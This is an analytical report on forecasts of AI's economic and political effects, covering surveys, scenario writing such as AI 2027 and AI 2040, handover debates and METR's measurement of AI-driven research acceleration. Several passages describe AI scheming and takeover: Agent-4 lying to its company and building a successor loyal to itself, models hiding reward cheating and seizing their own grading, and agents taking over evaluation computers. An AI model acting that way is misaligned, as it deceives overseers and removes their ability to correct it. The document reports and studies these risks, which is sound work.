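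They then entered each person's answers in an economic model that Anthropic had published a month earlier. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the median American adult's answers imply growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's imply 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the difference. The model derived these growth rates, which nobody in either group forecast, from answers about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs.

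When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4%, or 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. The periods differ, since one figure is for 2030 and the other is an average for the preceding years. Even so, the contrast suggests that people's beliefs about AI and growth are inconsistent. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, as the anchoring explanation would predict, or Anthropic's model overestimates how much output time savings produce, for instance by allowing too little for bottlenecks. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas would probably doubt the model. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that they dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. They calculate that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a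 year, slightly less than the staff's answers imply.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, since it designed the survey and the model and sells the technology. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* notes that the value of AI companies depends largely on what people expect AI to do. The staff may know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they work among people who share their expectations, on tasks that suit AI unusually well. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 95% of them expect Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year, so few expect AI to shrink their own workplace that soon.

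The two polls also treated undecided people differently. The public could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left out the 12–21% who did so on each question. The staff could only skip questions. Counting the undecided would lower the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery below 39%, so leaving them out, if anything, makes the gap between the public and the staff look smaller. The public figures appear stable. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the implied growth rate was 5.6%, although the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%.

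### Which policies they favour

Karger and colleagues asked respondents about six policies for the United States.

| Policy | Terms | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 72% for, 20% against |
| Better unemployment insurance | 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62% for |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | Federal spending of 0.4% of output a year | 56% for |
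| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult, paid for by a 15% sales tax (VAT) | 37% for, 38% against |
| Tax on computing | $50 per megawatt-hour for heavy users, returned to consumers | 46% against |
| Job guarantee | A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 14% for, 57% against |

The public was much keener than economists on the broad programmes. Among the public, 57% supported a job guarantee, four times the share among economists, and 48% supported basic income. The two groups' economic forecasts are too similar to explain the gap. Economists opposed the job guarantee even though they thought it would raise labour force participation more than any other policy on the list.

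They expected retraining to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. They forecast participation that year of 61.5% in the slow scenario and 59.3% in the rapid one, so retraining would close almost half of the gap. It is much less clear whether retraining would still work decades later, because people can retrain only for jobs that machines haven't taken. Several economists warned that automation could overwhelm such programmes.

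Karger and colleagues didn't specify a scenario when they asked about support, so the preference for retraining reflects the future economists consider likely, in which most people still work. It doesn't show what they would favour if machines could do every job. Some respondents thought basic income would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly, but the economists gave it less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. The list also omits a general tax on capital, which Trammell, one of the study's co-authors, considers essential for limiting inequality after full automation.

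## How written scenarios fill the years after full automation

Surveys and growth models give dates and rates, but they leave out who makes the decisions and why one event leads to the next. Scenario writers have to supply both. This detail helps readers find weak steps, but it can also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening.

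*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a transition of decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence without an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", describes governments deliberately slowing AI down.

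| | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology | Gradual Disempowerment | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens first | AI takes over AI research | Firms slowly find uses for each new ability | AI becomes the better choice in one role after another | The US and China agree to pause |
| How long it takes | Months to superintelligence, then about a year to mass-produced robots | Decades | No fixed schedule | About a decade |
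| Who decides | A few executives and officials, and in one ending AI | Users, firms and regulators | Nobody in particular | Governments |
| How people live | Rich and without jobs, until one ending kills them | Many supervise AI | Perhaps well, but with less and less say | On a large public dividend |
| Main assumption | Research can speed up enormously on limited chips | People can control machines more capable than they are | Institutions serve people because they need them | Rival governments keep a deal |

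### AI 2027 after the superhuman researcher

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained the reasons for writing it in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with Patel. He said company leaders were promising AGI within three years and superintelligence within five, and most people thought this was crazy. He and his co-authors wanted to show the steps in between, month by month. He added that forecasts of this kind usually end in humiliation.

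By September 2027 in the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher named Agent-4. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which equals the thinking time of 15 million researchers. The supply of chips limits experiments, so progress in algorithms speeds up only about 50-fold. At that pace, three months produce more than 12 years of ordinary progress, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

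The rest of the story depends on this step. If research labour were a poor substitute for chips, 15 million researchers might do little more than double the pace. The scenario therefore works only if AI researchers learn far more from each experiment than people do.

In October a leaked memo reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. A small committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only months behind. The scenario has one ending for each choice.

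If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and officials trust it with more and more during 2028. The US and China set up special economic zones, where AI can build without the usual permits. People directed by AI convert existing factories to make robots, and the robots build more factories. The zones soon produce about a million robots a month. Most people lose their jobs, but tax revenue is soaring and the government pays them generously. In 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

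If the committee slows down, OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, finds proof that it has been lying, and shuts it down. The company returns to an older model and trains safer successors whose reasoning people can read. The US government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power, which preserves its lead over China. OpenBrain still has a superintelligence by about spring 2028, a few months later than in the other ending. The zones and robot factories also follow in this ending, and poverty largely disappears. But the committee controls the superintelligence, which gives a handful of people power over everyone else.

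The two endings would look much alike to an ordinary person until 2030, with rapid growth, widespread job losses and generous payments in both. Rising living standards after full automation would therefore be weak evidence that people still controlled the AI.

Robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, within roughly a year of superintelligence, which is faster than outside estimates support. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume people run the expansion. Better planning might close some of the gap, but it's harder to see how it would shorten the time concrete takes to set or machine tools take to arrive.

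In the story, AI masters coding in March 2027, but by December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this to take about three to five years longer. In April and August 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier, and in November they returned to 2027 as their date for the superhuman researcher. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. This supports the scenario's early steps but not the later ones, such as the robot zones, which depend on different assumptions.

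The AI Futures Project has also become blunter about how its scenarios end. In its introduction to the new scenario, it sums up *AI 2027* as a prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. So the group doesn't regard the ending in which the committee slows down as a success.

### Decades of supervising machines

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually bring as much change as the Industrial Revolution did. They divide the process into inventing methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organizations to use the products. Different things limit how fast each step can go, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't remove the limits on the other two.

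"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but when outside researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Developers often learn about such failures only from real use, and where failures are dangerous, regulators and customers won't let them release products quickly. Firms also have to reorganize before they benefit, as factories did when they switched to electric power.

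Narayanan and Kapoor expect work to change as it did during industrialization, when machines took over much manual labour and people moved into running the machines. As AI takes over mental tasks, more jobs would consist of telling AI what to do, checking the results and limiting what it can access. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change the world. An extremely capable AI could still have little power if people restricted its access. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

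This future is hard to reconcile with HLMI as the surveys define it. Supervising AI is a task, so machines would by definition do it better and more cheaply than people. People would keep such jobs only because the law or customers insisted, or because HLMI was still far away. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore mostly describes the decades leading up to full automation and covers little of the period after it.

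Members of both teams discussed their disagreement in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon. Much of the dispute is thus about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. They still disagree about how much real-world experience AI would need before it could do everything.

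### When institutions stop needing people

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that firms will keep people in charge of AI. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* argues that owners would have a strong incentive to remove people who only slow the company down. The paper, which is adapted from a lecture and stresses that its views are the author's own, imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts, allocates capital and manufactures. For example, if the AI needs an hour for each step and a manager takes a day to approve it, removing the manager makes the company 25 times as fast. A competitor that keeps its managers would struggle to survive.

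Kulveit and colleagues had already extended this argument beyond business. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they can't function without them:

- Firms need workers, and workers' wages make them customers. If AI does the work, production can shift towards whatever the owners of AI, or other AI systems, want to buy.
- States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies could afford to ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do.
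- Culture spreads through people, who drop ideas that harm them. If AI writes most of what people read and keeps many of them company, ideas can spread without doing their human audience any good.

These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that earned more from AI could buy more political influence, and people used to AI would be less likely to object. This could happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asks, and each replacement might be sensible by itself.

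Governments could quickly become less dependent on workers for tax revenue. If wages and profits are taxed at the same rate, workers pay 60% of the tax when wages make up 60% of income, but only 5% when wages fall to 5% of income. At that point, a strike by every worker in the country would barely affect the budget.

Critics of the paper point out that people would still own property and have votes, and argue that with aligned AI advisers they could see the danger early and agree on rules to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument partly answers this, because knowing about a problem doesn't help people who lose out by acting alone. A firm that keeps its staff on principle still loses customers to one that doesn't. Ownership and votes also depend on courts, police and armies to enforce them, and AI might run those as well.

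But the critics have a good point about timing. While people still do a substantial part of the work, they can strike, vote and refuse to serve, and governments have passed laws against profitable practices before. The danger is greatest if people wait until they have lost that leverage. How long they have depends on how fast AI is adopted, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no dates. People would have decades to respond in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but about a year in *AI 2027*.

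### Christiano's forecast for the next year

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself. He began the lectures, presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

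He expects acceleration because AI companies are automating their own research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning followed. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. He said that if the next four years matched the progress since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster.

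Loss of control would begin with ordinary training. Developers reward models for high scores, and some models learn to cheat. When developers punish the cheating, some learn to hide it better. As research becomes too complicated for people to follow, developers rely on AI to check AI, and hidden cheating becomes harder to find. A capable group of AI systems might then seize control of its own grading, and would have to stop people from taking it back.

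Christiano sees the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 as an early version of an AI takeover. AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the incident lacked two main features of a takeover: the agents didn't treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) says many readers will disagree with the claim that such an incident could snowball. He lists several milder outcomes. The AI might stop once it had its reward, decide that going further was too risky, or give itself away while people could still act.

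Christiano's estimates rose quickly in the autumn:

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control within a year | 4% | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Loss of control within three years | 15% | "high", with no figure |
| AI research keeps accelerating | 50% | about two-thirds |

The September figures and the odds of acceleration come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The OpenAI board member calls all such numbers subjective. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if AI is built as fast as possible. These forecasts are for different conditions, so their product should not be presented as his estimate.

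In the surveys, the median AI researcher gave only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years after HLMI. Christiano gives more than three times that chance to superintelligence within one year of today's systems. The difference comes partly from definitions, since his superintelligence would not need robots ready for every job, but much of it is a disagreement about speed. Mother Jones describes a government overthrow within months as an outlier view even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect extreme risks to be some years away.

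The word "control" is also ambiguous. After Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee quoted on thezvi complained that some people use the phrase for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Christiano's definition is closer to a coup, which would happen at a particular time, while the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* might not have a clear date.

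### Would aligned superintelligence mean handing over power?

In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic believe humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI if alignment works and the AI wants what people want. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes little sense for people to insist on driving.

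The report quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and that AI might lead laboratories and give orders to human researchers. He had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considers letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but has a mixed view of letting it finish specific jobs, such as designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He wants AI to answer to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accepted that society may need limits on AI that builds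 its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't say where those limits should lie, and that by Anthropic's account Claude wrote over 90% of the additions to the company's code in September.

OpenAI replied with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also reject a gradual handover and recognize that competition could cause one by accident.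 Altman had sounded more relaxed in February, when he said he ultimately wanted an AI to run OpenAI (Agarwal 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*).

Both companies' answers depend on separating work from government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's influence over government rests partly on the work they do, which is a reason to doubt that the separation would last. Even if a country forbade AI to hold office, its officials might do no more than approve what AI had drafted.

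Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses the same problem to argue for a partial handover. It distinguishes successionists, who want AI to replace people even at people's expense, from "handoverists", who think aligned AI in positions of power may best serve people's own interests. Alexander argues that would-be tyrants fail today because they need workers and soldiers who believe in democracy. If AI that obeys orders replaces those workers and soldiers, a president or a small group could use it to take over. The safest replacement might be military AI that is loyal to democracy itself and refuses illegal orders.

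His stronger versions include an AI that people could elect president, and a parliament in which each citizen's AI representative votes as that citizen would with more time and knowledge. Citizens could override their representatives.

Deciding what an automated army should be loyal to is difficult, because an army that obeys its commanders can be used in a coup, while one that follows its own understanding of democracy can't be corrected if that understanding is wrong. Alexander admits that relying on such an army would be more final than relying on human soldiers. All his versions also need alignment to work extremely well, and Christiano doubts that it will.

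On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz rejects Alexander's conclusion. He also rejects the charge that Anthropic plans a handover, because he thinks the companies have no plan at all. In a return to the argument in December, he expects strong pressure towards a handover once superintelligence exists and thinks every known alternative looks worse in some way, so he concludes that nobody should build it without a good answer. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would be such an answer if someone could enforce them, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how to enforce them and what role governments would have.

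### How people would get an income

In all of these scenarios except *AI as Normal Technology*, most people eventually need an income that doesn't come from work. Proposals for providing it take three main forms.

The simplest arrangement is a transfer, in which the government taxes AI companies or their owners and pays everyone. Both endings of *AI 2027* include generous payments. *AI 2040* has a "Citizen's Dividend", which the government funds with income from the use of AI and robots. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the dividend reaches about $1 million a year for each American in 2035, when output is growing by about 100% a year.

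For 340 million people, that sum comes to $340 trillion a year, about 11 times current American output of around $30 trillion. If output doubled every year from 2030, it would reach $960 trillion by 2035, and the dividend would take 35% of it. If growth instead climbed evenly from 20% in the first year to 100% in the fifth, output would be only about $290 trillion, less than the dividend. The figure therefore requires growth near 100% for most of the period, unless it includes higher prices or income from abroad.

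A second approach gives people a stake in capital. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, alongside a 2.5% tax on privately held land. The fund would pay every adult in money and shares. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after ten years. Unlike a fixed payment, which would fall behind, a stake grows with the companies, so it can keep up with an economy in which nearly all income goes to capital.

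In 2024 Altman suggested a third approach, called universal basic compute. Everyone would receive a share of the computing power that runs a leading AI, and could use it, sell it or give it away. In Restrepo's model a worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace them, so a share big enough to do one person's job would bring in what that job pays. If the share were a single chip, its value would fall as factories made more chips, whereas a fixed percentage of the world's computing power would grow with the total.

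Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and Mills both describe a stranger possibility, in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. This would settle who gets an income, but people would give up part of their power to decide it.

None of these arrangements fully protects people from gradual disempowerment, because recipients would depend on whoever enforces them. Shares and computing power are somewhat safer than yearly payments, because a government would have to confiscate them, whereas it could end the payments just by not sending them. Timing also matters, because workers would have far less to bargain with for a stake once employers no longer needed them.

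### What a slowdown would lengthen

In *AI 2040*, AI would take over AI research and reach superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. ITmedia sets out its stages:

| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium that manages AI |
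| 2030–2035 | Countries hold AI at the level of top human experts while robots and AI take over about 85% of labour |
| 2035–2039 | The limit stays while researchers learn to train honest AI and verify that it is safe |
| From 2040 | Countries loosen the limit step by step and may transfer control of infrastructure and armies to AI |

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* differ in the order of events as well as how long they take. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes first and then designs the robot economy. In *AI 2040*, machines take over most work while AI is still no better than the best people, and superintelligence comes afterwards. The plan in *AI 2040* adds ten years to the timeline for AI capabilities but hardly slows adoption. Amodei thinks society may instead have to slow some uses of AI so that people can adapt to losing their jobs.

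The length of the delay also depends on the kind of limit. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that countries might cap how much AI could improve each year, which would lengthen a takeoff in proportion to the slowdown. At a tenth of the uncapped speed, the roughly four months between superhuman researcher and superintelligence in *AI 2027* would become more than three years. OpenAI's newer proposal limits how capable AI may become relative to people, so the delay could last as long as the safeguards remained inadequate.

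Either limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity values and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its AI kept getting better at research.

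Companies acting alone can achieve much less. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. A six-week delay pushes back later milestones by six weeks at most, and by less if research continues on existing models. A company with a six-month lead can stop for about six months before a rival catches up. Christiano warns that the lead could vanish overnight if someone stole the model. He wants companies to slow down now and improve their security, so that a longer pause is possible when it matters most.

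*AI 2040* tries to end the race with a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in the story the US makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to undermine the plan. The plan makes all AI research public and adopts "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate parallel to nuclear deterrence. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the political cooperation to a fairy tale, but agrees that existing AI could support years of growth during a pause if companies built enough data centres. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. The weaknesses of *AI 2040* are therefore easier to see, though rival plans may have equally serious ones.

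One weakness is that progress could speed up once the limit ends. If output doubled every year from 2030 to 2040 and the stock of chips grew with it, there would be about a thousand times as many chips by 2040. Researchers could then move from expert-level AI to superintelligence much faster than in 2030, unless verification at each step slowed them down. The decade of delay would give people more time to prepare for that last stage, but could also shorten it.

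In the scenario, the pause begins in 2029, but four months after publishing it, its authors were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. If that forecast is right, governments following the plan's dates would start negotiating after AI had taken over AI research. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement.

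## Checking the forecasts against what has been measured

Forecasts of what happens after machines can do every task can be partly checked long before then. If AI will far surpass human ability soon after it takes over AI research, then research at the leading AI companies should already be speeding up. If employers will replace people within a few years of machines matching them, they should already be doing so in the few jobs that machines can do from start to finish. Output and incomes should change last, so the early sign for them is whether cheaper work leads to more finished products.

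A measurement helps us choose between forecasts only if they imply different results. Suppose a reader thinks a short transition and a long one are equally likely. She thinks AI research had an 80% chance of speeding up by 2026 if the transition will be short, but only a 40% chance if it will be long. Evidence of a speed-up then moves her odds to 2 to 1 in favour of a short transition. Flat company profits should move her odds much less, because profits could easily be flat this early in either case.

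### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The most direct measurement for the capability clock is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

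METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

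METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, with AI mostly assisting human researchers. On that estimate, AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This matches the acceleration behind Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

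The 1.9 also depends on how the analysts handle the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The distinction matters for forecasts because a one-time jump doesn't make later growth faster. Benjamin Todd had earlier suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute might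 explain Mythos. METR's finding about compute counts against that explanation, but not against a jump with some other cause.

Outsiders can't settle whether the acceleration will last, because the case that it will rests on models they have never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these internal models, which finished training between July and October.

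### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

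KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be moving fast. But its earlier public statements understated its speed. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

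In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Company statements that AI has reached a given capability are likely to come late and be cautiously worded.

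Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its lower figure of 1.3 is at the top of it.

### Faster tests and slower work

Other measurements of how much AI helps with research range from modest to very large. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

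Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line is as useful as before. He gives this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value. A programmer may use AI to finish ten small tools in a day, but if nobody would have built nine of them without AI, the gain in speed is much larger than the gain in value.

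Randomised trials don't rely on self-reports, but they can err in the opposite direction. In a February update on its trials, METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case the trial made them work without AI. If many developers do this, the trial leaves out the tasks where AI saves the most time.

Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, whereas real work is messy. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the tests suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would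 predict.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which covers only well-specified tasks at a different company. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. But if his figures are typical, progress towards machines that can do *every* task is slower than progress on tests. Better tests may not come soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

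### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR measured progress while Anthropic's resources were still growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself only if

return to research × extra effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

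The return to research is r from the software takeoff calculation. Software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The last number is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

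Each doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, research effort roughly doubles too. With a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so it takes as long as the last one. If each point raises research effort by more than 15%, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

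4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and the next doubling would take about a third longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, but also that the benefit of each point has been rising.

METR's later figures don't overturn this. Staff said the newest model made them about twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. The index was rising by about 29 points a year, or 7 in three months, so a doubling in that time would be about 10% per point, still below 15% even if the polls are accurate. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress while companies keep buying chips.

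This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates, though. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold increase. With the higher figure, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if the engineers' gain was really twofold, the estimate falls to about 4% and the loop is again too weak. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months.

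Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. As AI reduces the computing power that process needs, total efficiency rises quickly at first but can never more than double, because the other process still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured only the early, rapid rise could mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

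Narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, may also remain separate from the broader abilities that most jobs need. AI could get much better at improving its own test scores while learning little about managing a hospital ward. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn new jobs quickly, and the acceleration would then spread to those jobs.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view changed several times and it is not confident. Twelve months is also too short to cover most of the period after machines can do every task. The acceleration of 2026 is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research with people still in charge, but weaker evidence about how long the acceleration would last without them.

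AI companies could reduce the uncertainty without publishing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little, computing power is already the bottleneck, and a rapid takeoff on fixed hardware is much less likely.

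### More code, somewhat more software

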